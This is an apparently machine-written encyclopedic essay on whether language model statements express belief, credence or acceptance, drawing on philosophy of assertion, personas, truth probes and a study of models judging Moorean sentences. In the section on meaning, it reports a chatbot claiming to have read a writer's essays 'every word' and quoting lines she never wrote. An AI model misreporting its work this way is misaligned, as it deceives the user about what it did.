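# Whether language model assertions express belief, credence or acceptance

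## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that generates text, much of it plain statements of fact such as "The bridge is safe". When a person makes such a statement, it normally expresses a state of mind. The speaker may believe that the bridge is safe, think it likely, take it for granted for the sake of some task, or repeat it because people on her side hold it. Philosophers have spent decades working out how these states differ. Whether a model's statements express any of them, and which, is a newer question and still open.

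Suppose a model says "The bridge is safe" in four situations. In the first, a driver asks about the bridge on her road, and the model answers in its default voice, with no special instructions. In the second, it gives her the same answer but would put the chance that the bridge is safe at 80% if she asked for a number. In the third, it is planning delivery routes under instructions to assume that the bridge passed its inspection. In the fourth, it speaks as a loyal member of a residents' group that has fought for years to keep the bridge open and holds, as a group, that the bridge is safe.

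The words are the same whether they express belief, credence or acceptance. The differences should appear when an engineer reports a crack, when a full school bus has to cross the bridge instead of a van, or when the same question comes up in another conversation, away from the task and the group.

| Situation | A crack report arrives | A school bus must cross | The setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
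| Default answer | The model withdraws the sentence | The sentence stands, since a bus is no evidence about steel, but the model may advise a check | Same answer |
| 80% estimate | The figure falls by as much as the evidence warrants | The figure stays, the advice may flip | Same figure |
| Assumed inspection | The plan keeps the premise until someone lifts the instruction | The premise becomes too risky to rely on | The premise lapses with the task |
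| Group member | The sentence stays, with some reason to discount the report | The words stay, but the bus may quietly take another road | The sentence fades when the group is absent |

We can calculate exactly how the 80% estimate should change with new evidence. An 80% chance that the bridge is safe means odds of 4 to 1. If a crack report is eight times as likely for an unsafe bridge as for a safe one, Bayes's rule divides those odds by eight, which leaves 1 to 2, or about 33%. Higher stakes can change the advice without changing the estimate. Suppose a detour means a loss of 1 unit and a collapse means a loss of *L*. Crossing has an expected loss of 0.2 × *L*, so it is better than the detour only if *L* is below 5. A school bus raises *L* far above 5, so the advice changes to taking the detour.

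The table describes how people in each state of mind typically behave, but a person can be in more than one at once. A loyal resident, for example, may also sincerely believe that the bridge is safe. Models raise a further difficulty, since a model may keep defending the bridge in the resident's voice only because its instructions assigned it that role. In that case, its loyalty is another premise of the task.

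### Attitude, content and functional role

Philosophers describe states of this kind with a schema that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) writes as "S A that P". S is the subject who has the state, P is the proposition, and A is the attitude, the way the subject relates to the proposition. If one person hopes that the bridge is safe and another doubts it, their attitudes differ but have the same content, the proposition that the bridge is safe.

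On a common view, an attitude is a belief rather than a hope because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) divides this role into input conditions (the events that produce or revise the state), output conditions (the actions it leads to) and internal conditions (how it interacts with other mental states). The columns of the bridge table are rough tests of these conditions. A functional role does not depend on what the thing is made of. *Belief* gives the example of a hard drive, which can use magnetic tape or lasers and counts as a hard drive because of what it does for a computer. The fact that language models have no brains therefore does not by itself settle whether they have beliefs.

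*Belief* is taking a proposition to be true outright. It requires no conscious reflection, and in philosophical usage it does not imply doubt, although "I believe so" often does in ordinary English. Seeing a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and believing two premises typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. A driver who believes that a bridge is safe and wants to reach the other side will, other things equal, form the intention to cross. If someone asks her in conditions that favour sincerity, she will assert that it is safe. Writers who contrast this attitude with a religious one call it *factual belief*.

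*Credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 0 is certainty that the proposition is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. One standard way to determine the number is by betting. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is safe should pay at most $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is safe and nothing otherwise. Lotteries make it hard to define belief as high credence. A ticket holder may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. Philosophers still dispute whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one.

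*Acceptance* is treating a proposition as a premise in some context, whether or not one believes it. For example, a scientist may build years of research on a theory she does not think is literally true. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman, among others, distinguish acceptance from belief because it is more voluntary and more closely tied to a particular purpose. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* instead defends the view that acceptance, though different from belief proper, depends on it and is therefore a kind of belief.

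A *group-identity commitment* is an attitude that serves to mark its holder as a member of a group. It can do this whether or not the proposition is true, so the holder may keep it despite contrary evidence. The Stanford encyclopedia's examples are that God is a Trinity and that the Earth is flat. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that the religious cases are a different attitude from factual belief. Critics reply that they are ordinary beliefs whose response to evidence is masked by some other motive, such as protecting one's self-image.

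Van Leeuwen calls the religious attitude "religious credence", a term that can mislead badly because it does not refer to a probability between 0 and 1. Credence in the probabilistic sense, such as a credence of 0.8 in the bridge, has nothing to do with faith or membership. From here on, *credence* alone always means degree of belief, and Van Leeuwen's attitude is always called *religious credence*.

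### How a model comes to produce an assertion

An assertion is a speech act that presents a proposition as true and makes the speaker answerable for it, though theories of assertion disagree about what that demands. A model arrives at a sentence of this form one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

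$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After "The bridge is", a language model might assign a probability of 0.30 to the token "safe", 0.15 to "closed" and almost zero to "banana". The system then samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer ends.

The 0.30 estimates how likely "safe" is to be the next word, and is not a credence of 30% that the bridge is safe. Some of the remaining probability goes to words like "long" and "old", which could also describe a safe bridge. Keeling and Street (2024) argue more generally, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, that talk of a model's confidence cannot be mere shorthand for these probabilities, because researchers credit models with confidence in many propositions that are not about which token comes next. Sampling also means that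 the same question may yield "safe" on one run and "closed" on another.

Training determines the scores. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token of an existing passage, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The passages come from engineers, novelists, partisans and liars. Post-training then shapes this text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Some post-training also aims to shape the model's manner and values. The RLHF Book's *Lecture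 13* describes "character training", which is meant to give the model a stable base personality that underlies every conversation.

Instructions come last, as text in the same sequence as the driver's question. "Assume that the bridge passed its inspection" affects the answer by changing the probabilities of what follows. A genuine inspection certificate pasted into the conversation would also reach the network as text in that sequence. A person ordinarily knows whether she has been asked to assume something or given evidence for it, but only experiments can show whether a network represents that difference.

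### Weights, instance and persona

The schema "S A that P" also needs an S. If somebody believes that the bridge is safe, who is it?

One candidate is the *weights*, the trained parameters that define the model. But the same weights serve many conversations, do not change during any of them, and can produce "safe" for one user and "unsafe" for the next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that David Chalmers rejects the weights partly on these grounds.

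An *instance* is one run of a model on one conversation. A provider may process successive turns in different data centres, and one chip may serve many conversations at once, so an instance is not a particular machine. Jonathan Birch infers that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion and that little more than a transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more than the transcript carries over. The network stores intermediate results for each token, and an operation called attention retrieves them when the network computes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens (8 per layer, across 80 layers, to each of 100 tokens). This is a good reply to the claim that only text persists, but the number of links does not by itself show that any of them carries a belief.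 Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes what he calls "quasi-beliefs" to the thread of the conversation, which he thinks can continue even when the provider switches models midway.

A *persona* is the character in whose voice the model speaks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the default answer about the bridge comes from a character, just as the loyal resident's answer does. The proposal may be incomplete. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *The persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training also gives the system goals that belong to no character. Personas can also overlap. In one exchange from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B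 whether it was a language model while it was playing an engineer, and it replied that it was both. When they pushed its internal activity away from the Assistant, it denied being a language model.

Beckmann and Butlin end with three serious candidates for a mind: the instance, the stretch of an instance during which one persona is active, and the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, place the character's mind in the exchange between user and model, not inside the network. These choices affect the bridge case because the loyal resident could hold a group-identity commitment that the Assistant lacks, even though the same weights produce both. If it does, "Does the model believe it?" has no single answer until someone says which S is meant.

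### Truth probes

Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a sentence. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that takes only these activations as input. To train one, a researcher gives the model many statements already known to be true or false, records the activations (often those at the last token), and fits a rule that separates the two groups. For a linear probe, this amounts to finding a direction in the space of activations along which true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. The researcher can then apply the probe to the activations for "The bridge is safe" and compare the result with the model's stated answer.

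High accuracy does not show that the probe has found a belief. The known statements have to be well-settled facts, and on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. The probe may be detecting one of these instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built on statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. They therefore say that, besides being accurate, the representation should be coherent across negations and rewordings and work the same way for different subjects, and that the model should use it to produce its output. Researchers can test this last condition by altering the activations and checking whether the answer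 changes.

Even a probe that passed every one of these tests would fail to distinguish some of the bridge cases. A network might mark "the bridge is safe" as true because it has evidence for it or because its instructions stipulate it, and the probe would give the same result in both cases. The result can also depend on the persona the model adopts. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction that separated true from false claims shifted with the persona, and work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which the model's truth representations stayed largely intact when it played convincing historical roles. Researchers therefore need to record which persona the model had adopted when they took a probe reading.

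### Why the classification matters

These distinctions matter to the driver at the bridge because they affect whether she should cross. If the sentence expresses a belief formed on evidence, it gives her some reason to cross. If it reports a credence of 0.8, she should be told the number, because with a bus behind her it may be a reason not to cross. If the sentence rests on an assumed inspection, it is only as reliable as that assumption. The resident's sentence is better evidence about the residents than about the steel.

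Whether a model can be blamed for a false statement also depends on the classification. Lying is usually understood as asserting what one believes to be false, so a model's false statement is a lie only if the model, or its persona, has a contrary belief. Otherwise, the statement may be an error or a premise that someone else supplied. Researchers build truth probes in large part because they hope to detect when a model's statements contradict what it internally represents as true.

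Whether an assertion expresses belief or acceptance also affects how well it predicts what the model will do. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. If those reasons play no part in how it reaches its recommendations, they are a poor guide to whom it will recommend next. Likewise, a model that merely accepts that the bridge is safe while planning deliveries may route trucks over it, then advise against crossing it in the next conversation.

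## What an assertion says about its speaker

A driver who hears "The bridge is safe" from a neighbour normally concludes that the neighbour believes it. If sincerity means believing what one asserts, this conclusion is true by definition for every sincere assertion. But in a looser sense, a speaker is sincere as long as she is not trying to mislead anyone, and whether she must also believe what she asserts is an open question. Philosophers have approached this question mainly through a sentence that nobody seems able to assert.

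### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". A *Moorean sentence* is a sentence of this kind, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". It has the form $p \land \neg B(p)$, where $B(p)$ means that the speaker believes *p*. Unlike a contradiction ($p \land \neg p$), it can be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. The sentence stops being absurd when someone else describes the same facts ("It is raining, but she doesn't believe that it is") or when the speaker describes her past self ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it"). The absurdity must therefore come from asserting the sentence about oneself in the present.

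Moore explained the absurdity of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" by saying that a speaker who asserts *p* implies that she believes *p*. Max Black and Donald Davidson later said, slightly differently, that she *represents herself* as believing it. The first half of the sentence represents her as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies that she does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that it is hard to say exactly what "represents" means here. Someone who says "There are black swans" is not also claiming that she believes it. If she were, her claim would be partly false whenever she lacked the belief, even if there were black swans. But she does more than an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage. The actor represents his character as believing this, and the audience doesn't take him to believe it himself. A model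 speaking as a persona may be more like the actor than like the person talking about swans.

A liar also represents herself as believing what she says, which is why lies work. Moore's diagnosis is therefore about how speakers present themselves when they assert something, and a hearer needs further reason to think they believe it.

### What asserting consists in

Accounts of assertion differ over how closely it is tied to belief. The tie is closest on the view that asserting is *expressing a belief*. Gottlob Frege called an assertion the outward sign of a judgment. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish hold that a speaker expresses a belief when she intends her hearer to take her words as a reason to think she has it. This covers liars, who intend exactly that. But a spokesman who repeats a denial he knows nobody will believe is surely asserting something, and the account fits his case badly.

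On a second account, asserting is *taking on a commitment*. Charles Sanders Peirce compared it to accepting a penalty if the claim turns out false. Robert Brandom holds that the speaker commits herself to defending the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises her hearers to assert whatever follows from it. Like a signature on a contract, this commitment binds even an insincere speaker. A hearer can infer belief only indirectly, from the fact that people seldom accept liability for claims they think are false.

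Robert Stalnaker describes assertion by its effect on a conversation. The participants share a *common ground*, the propositions they take for granted, which leaves open a set of ways the world might be. Suppose two drivers have settled neither whether a bridge is safe nor whether it is open, which leaves four possibilities. If one says "The bridge is safe" and the other accepts it, they rule out the two possibilities in which the bridge is unsafe. Repeating the sentence would then add nothing, and denying it would conflict with what they now presuppose. Stalnaker requires only that the participants accept what enters the common ground for the purposes of the conversation. Assumptions and conjectures enter it in the same way, so his account does not by itself distinguish an assertion from "Let's suppose that the bridge is safe".

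Most of the recent debate concerns a fourth idea, that assertion is the act *governed by a particular norm*. Timothy Williamson proposed that one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*. A lie is still an assertion on this view, because what makes an act an assertion is that the rule applies to it, whether or not the speaker obeys. The knowledge norm neatly explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" also sounds absurd. To assert it properly, the speaker would have to know both halves. Writing $K$ for "the speaker knows that", and using the fact that whatever is known is true, we get:

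$$K(p \land \neg Kp) \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \land K\neg Kp \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \land \neg Kp$$

The last line is a contradiction, so nobody can properly assert the sentence. A belief norm (assert only what you believe) gives a weaker result for Moore's original sentence. The speaker would have to believe both that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining. That is possible, but she would be wrong about her own mind. A justification norm (assert only what you have good reason to believe) gives a still weaker result, because a person could have good evidence that it is raining and good evidence that she is not convinced.

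The norms also disagree about more ordinary cases:

| Case | Knowledge norm | Belief norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| A speaker says "I have a cat at home" just after thieves, unforeseeably, took it | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| A speaker believes a claim on a mere hunch | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
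| A speaker has strong evidence for a claim but does not believe it | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

Experiments on ordinary speakers first seemed to favour the knowledge norm. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no. Reuter and Brössel objected that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that Turri had asked what she *should* say rather than what she was permitted to say. When they changed both features, most participants gave answers that fit norms that do not require truth. Kneer likewise found that large majorities allow well-supported false assertions but do not think a hunch is enough. Marsili and Wiegmann then showed that Turri's participants had read "should" as asking what would serve Maria's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that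 the latest studies favour the justification norm, though more research is needed. If so, a proper assertion is mainly a sign that the speaker has good grounds for it. Speakers with good grounds for a claim usually believe it, but the last row of the table describes one who does not.

### Asserting what one does not believe

The best-known speaker of this kind is Jennifer Lackey's Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade and firmly believes in creationism. Stella recognises that the evidence supports evolution and thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion*. In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) argues that speakers can assert what they do not know without being open to any relevant criticism, so proper assertion does not require knowledge. Stella's case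 counts equally against a norm requiring belief. Lackey's alternative, which Stella satisfies, requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim and that she assert it at least partly for that reason.

One reply is that Stella is only presenting the curriculum, which is a different speech act from asserting. But her pupils may repeat the claim on her authority, and she has to defend it or take it back if one of them challenges it. On the commitment account, that is what asserting involves. Others grant that she asserts and say that she breaks the norm for a good reason, like someone who lies to save a life. The comparison is strained, because a life-saving lie works by giving someone a false belief, whereas Stella's pupils end up better informed about human origins.

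A more interesting defence of the knowledge norm separates belief from acceptance and commitment. Stella may not feel convinced of evolution but still be committed to it in the way that knowing and asserting require. This defence preserves the norm, but it means a hearer can no longer infer "she believes it" from "she asserted it". Ferreira Filho (2025) argues instead, in *From objections to KNA*, that the norm should concern what the hearer needs, and that defenders of the knowledge norm have confused demands on the person asserting with demands on the assertion.

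Stella's case does not refute Moore's diagnosis. If she added "but I don't believe it", the class would be baffled, because she had just presented herself as believing it. Pupils who conclude that their teacher believes in evolution reason sensibly but are wrong. Inferring belief from assertion is therefore a good default, but it fails when a role, such as a teacher's, determines what the speaker says. A scholar who defends a theory she does not believe may be another exception.

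### Asserting with little confidence

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) keep the link between assertion and belief but reject the assumption that assertion requires confidence. They argue that a speaker may properly assert something she neither knows nor is sure of, and sometimes something she thinks is probably false. Their norm is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion, but they think belief itself requires little confidence.

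Their evidence comes from everyday talk. Liam is 55% confident that his friend John is bringing Indian takeaway, and his remaining credence is split among Chinese, Thai and Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is an ordinary answer. In a lottery, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. "It'll be Claire" seems a fine answer to "Who do you think is going to win?", even though her chance is only 1 in 4. A host with 98 acceptances for a gala can say that 98 guests will come, even though, if each guest independently has a 1% chance of staying away, the probability that all of them come is $0.99^{98}$, or about 37%.

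The way people ask for and report assertions also suggests that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief without indicating how confident she is. "What do you think will happen in the race?" invites the reply "Joe will win". Someone who hears that reply can report that the speaker thinks Joe will win, but has no basis for reporting that she is certain. It is also normal to respond to an assertion with "Are you sure?" but strange to respond with "Do you think that?"

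Mandelkern and Dorst explain these patterns as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. If Mark asks what John will bring, "John will bring something" is almost certainly true but gives him almost no information, while "John will bring Indian" is more useful but riskier. When an error would have serious consequences, accuracy matters more, so speakers should keep to what they are surer of. The unhedged sentence "The bridge is safe" may therefore convey a best guess in one conversation and near certainty in another.

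The main obstacle is a Moorean sentence. If Liam need not know that John will bring Indian, it is unclear why he cannot say "He'll bring Indian, but I don't know that he will". Mandelkern and Dorst answer with the example of a quiz show contestant who has admitted that she does not know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host tells her to guess, she can acceptably say "The war started in 1760" (though it began in 1756). She can also say "I don't know whether the war started in 1760" if the host asks. Yet she cannot join the two with "but". The knowledge norm cannot explain this difference, because she lacks the knowledge whether she says the sentences separately or together. Moreover, "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" sounds just as bad. A norm of the same kind could explain that only by requiring absolute certainty for assertion, and people would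 then hardly ever be entitled to assert anything.

Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest a rule of *epistemic posturing*, which requires speakers to act as if they are absolutely certain of *p* while asserting it. The pretence lasts only for that speech act, so the contestant can then say in a new sentence that she was guessing. They admit they cannot say why such a rule would exist.

Defenders of the knowledge norm dispute many of these judgments. They say that the contestant would much more naturally answer "My guess is 1760", because the bare sentence conveys knowledge she has just denied having. They add that someone who is asked what they think can answer with something they know. "Liam thinks so" is also compatible with Liam's knowing, so such reports do not show that his assertion conveyed only belief. Some say that Liam and the contestant are predicting or guessing, and that assertions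 proper must meet a stricter standard. Mandelkern and Dorst respond that this helps only if guesses can be distinguished from assertions without appealing to the disputed norm.

The defenders have a stronger point about the purpose of norms. Hearers rely on assertion because something discourages groundless claims, and a rule that only requires speakers to act certain would discourage none. Mandelkern and Dorst also require speakers to believe what they assert. That helps somewhat, but it rules out little if a belief can be as weak as a 1-in-4 guess. Both sides still agree that someone who properly asserts *p* at least thinks that *p*. They disagree about how much more a hearer can infer. How much confidence belief requires is a separate question.

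### Moore's paradox in language models

Philosophers dispute whether a language model can assert anything, but researchers can test whether it understands what other people's assertions convey. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in 12 models. Eleven have public weights and come from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers ran each model with and without *reasoning*, the text a model generates before its answer.

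They built three sentences from each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". One was Moorean ("…but I don't believe that"), one coherent ("…but that's okay") and one contradictory ("…but it isn't"). They asked the model to imagine that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and then to say whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, as people do. Only Haiku with reasoning departed from this order. The size of the effect varied considerably. With reasoning, Qwen and Haiku rejected the Moorean sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

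A model could get this result by memorizing that a certain string of words is odd. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the second half of the sentence, or put other material between the halves. No model family accepted the altered versions more often than the originals, though a few individual models did. The researchers then kept the sentence fixed and changed what Robin was doing. In the new story, a teacher asks each pupil to read a worksheet sentence aloud and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Because she is reading the first half rather than asserting it, the oddness should disappear.

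| Sentence | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence that Robin reads aloud | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

The classroom story alone raised acceptance somewhat when the models did not reason. Acceptance rose much more for the sentence that Robin reads, which shows that most of the models' answers depended on whether she was asserting it.

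Zheng and colleagues next asked where these judgments come from. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener works out a speaker's situation by considering when such a speaker would choose those words:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

Here $S_1(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* says *u*, $P(s)$ is how likely *s* was beforehand, and $L_1(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener gives *s* after hearing *u*. If the speaker would never say *u* in some situation, the listener should rule that situation out, however likely it was beforehand.

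The researchers obtained a "speaker" from each model by describing 12 situations and asking how likely Robin was to say each of four things: *p*, not-*p*, that she doesn't know, and the Moorean sentence. They obtained a "listener" by giving the model one of these utterances and asking how likely each situation was. Both tests used 50 of the 200 propositions. In the most revealing situation, which resembles that of a visitor on a glass skywalk, Robin has checked and the evidence shows *p*, but a feeling makes her believe not-*p*. A justification norm lets her assert *p*, and even the Moorean sentence, while a belief norm allows only not-*p*.

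The speaker ratings from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku fitted the belief norm best. In the skywalk case, nearly every model rated it plausible that Robin would assert not-*p*, against her own evidence. K2 with reasoning fitted the two norms equally well. The listener ratings often didn't match the speaker ratings. As speakers, most of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models ruled out the Moorean sentence in the skywalk case, but as listeners the same models treated that case as a likely source of the sentence. Across the families, listeners allowed 2% to 34% of the situations that the same models had excluded as speakers, and reasoning raised this to 27% to 58%. Speaker and listener ratings matched in every situation for only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

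Two features of the method weaken these results. The speaker question asked what Robin was *likely* to say, so the ratings may reflect the fact that people usually say what they believe, rather than any view about what they are entitled to say. The analysis also counted small probabilities as "never", with cutoffs between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say the Moorean sentence 3% of the time in the skywalk case and 0.3% of the time in each of the other eleven. If all twelve cases were equally likely beforehand, a rational listener who heard the sentence would give the skywalk case a probability of 3 / (3 + 3.3), or about 48%. The study would count all twelve rates as "never" and record the 48% as a mismatch. This second objection is weaker for a model that rates Robin as likely to say the sentence in some other situation, such as reading aloud.

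The models' written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation that the models recall a rule about such sentences. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. When the prompt gave no context, about 70% of the texts across all models stated a rule, such as "sincere assertion implies belief", and immediately rejected the sentence. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such texts may not reflect the computation that produces the answer, so this is only supporting evidence.

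Even a perfect score would not show that a model believes what it asserts. Every question was about Robin's words and beliefs, and a model can learn the convention that links them from philosophical discussions in its training text, just as an atheist can learn which prayers a congregation would find improper. Failure would not show that the model lacks beliefs either, since many people who believe that it is raining have never considered why Moore's sentence is odd. To find out whether a model believes that the bridge is safe, researchers have to examine its own assertions about the bridge and whether anything in the model plays the role of the belief that those assertions would normally express.

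## The view that model outputs express no attitude

Looking inside a model for the belief behind "The bridge is safe" makes sense only if the sentence could express a belief. Many philosophers doubt that it could. If they are right, a driver who asks whether the model believes its answer, is fairly confident of it or merely accepts it for the task is asking a question with no answer, as she would be if she asked the same about a clock and the time it shows.

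Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish four claims about the sentences a model produces. The first is that they have no meaning, even though they look like English. The second is that they have their usual meaning but nobody has asserted them. The third is that they are moves in a game, either a game of conversation that the model plays or a game of make-believe that the user plays. The fourth, made by critics who call chatbot output "bullshit", is that they are produced without regard for truth. These claims need different evidence, and they are not all compatible. The first conflicts with the fourth, for example, because a meaningless sentence has no truth to disregard.

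### An early argument from word prediction

Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare language model only predicts sequences, so the distinction people draw between stating a fact, describing a novel and completing a rhyme does not exist for it. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", it has in effect estimated which words usually come next in public text. It does the same when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or a phrase about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was gone with "the Shire". A model may have learned that "Burundi" usually completes a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour, but on his view that is different from knowing any geography.

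A chatbot combines a language model with software that manages the turns of the dialogue and adds hidden text to set up the conversation. Shanahan thought it at least made sense to ask whether the whole system had beliefs, but he concluded that a simple question-answering system did not. A person who says where Burundi is can look at a map, ask someone who knows or argue the point, whereas the system could not check its words against anything outside its text. He did not rule out that a richer system could have beliefs.

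The weak step in this argument is the inference from what a network does to what it can contain. A network might predict "Burundi" well because it represents where the countries are. Shanahan considered this objection and replied that no mechanism inside the bare model could be sensitive to truth, since the model has no access to the world. His reply has less force against today's assistants, many of which can search the web, examine images and run code. Such an assistant can compare its claim about the bridge with an inspection record. Being able to check a claim is not the same as believing it, but Shanahan's main reason for denying that the whole system has beliefs was that it could not check its claims.

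Shanahan's position has also changed. From 2023 he and his colleagues described chatbots as playing characters. In a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he rejected the reading on which models are "just" predictors. He explained that his subject was how people should use words like "believes", not a hidden fact about the machines.

### Whether the sentences mean anything

"The bridge is safe" could be about a road bridge or a dental one, and a road bridge can be safe for a van but not for a bus. When a person says it, her intentions seem to settle what she has said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) build their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* on cases like this. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi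 and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her hearers would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to words that seem unambiguous. "Boot" means footwear in Canadian English and can mean a car's luggage space in British English, so a speaker's intention has to determine which variety she is speaking. They argue that every use of a word needs an intention to select the convention that applies, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and countless conventions could give them one. They conclude that the outputs of language models are meaningless, because the models learn from text alone, have no information about the things that words refer to, and so cannot have the right intentions. The claim about text alone no longer fits models that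 also learn from images, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that nothing in the way models are trained and process information gives them the attitudes that meaning requires.

Philosophers have reached the same conclusion with other arguments. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes two. The externalist argument is that words refer to things only through the right causal or social connections, which chatbots lack. The conventionalist argument is that people follow a convention only if they could do otherwise, as drivers could all keep to the other side of the road, but a chatbot can do only what its program determines.

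In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) base a reply on what people complain about when chatbots go wrong. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one essay "stunning" without having retrieved it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that calling such quotations "hallucinated" treats the sentences as meaningful and false. Earlier defenders of meaning, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, proposed rethinking the theory of language to fit machines, but Stone and Stojnić think a proper theory of human language already fits them. On their account, meaning depends on social conventions and on the mechanisms that produce speech, and what people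 say can differ from what they had in mind. For example, someone who means to say "turn right" but says "turn left" by mistake has still told the driver to turn left.

The complaint about hallucination does not show that the outputs are meaningful, because someone who thinks they are meaningless can rephrase it as the complaint that the words would be false if a person said them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain knowledge from them. The examples of Sita's "bat" and the mistaken "left" are also compatible, since Sita's intention determines which of two existing meanings "bat" has, while no intention could make "left" mean right. This leaves the question of what determines which conventional meaning applies when the speaker has no intentions. In the driver's case, her own question can determine it, since she has named the bridge and said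 that she is driving a van. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly allow that a user's prompt can determine what "tall" means in an output. Their argument is therefore stronger for a story that a model generates with no context to draw on than for an answer to a specific question.

Even proof that a chatbot's sentences have meaning would not show that the driver's answer expresses an attitude. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by its sentences, and their view does not require it to have a mind.

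### What more an assertion requires

A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone asserts nothing, even though the sentence has its usual meaning. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert, and argue that language models fail at least one of them.

The first requirement is that an entity's outputs have *descriptive functions*, meaning that they function to be true or informative. A model that has only been pre-trained fails this requirement because its outputs function to be statistically probable. If it continues a conspiracy theorist's blog post with more conspiracy theory, it is working as it should. Fine-tuning can make being informative part of the outputs' function, as when developers adjust a model so that its answers are correct or supported by a source. Butlin and Viebahn allow that such a model may meet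 the requirement.

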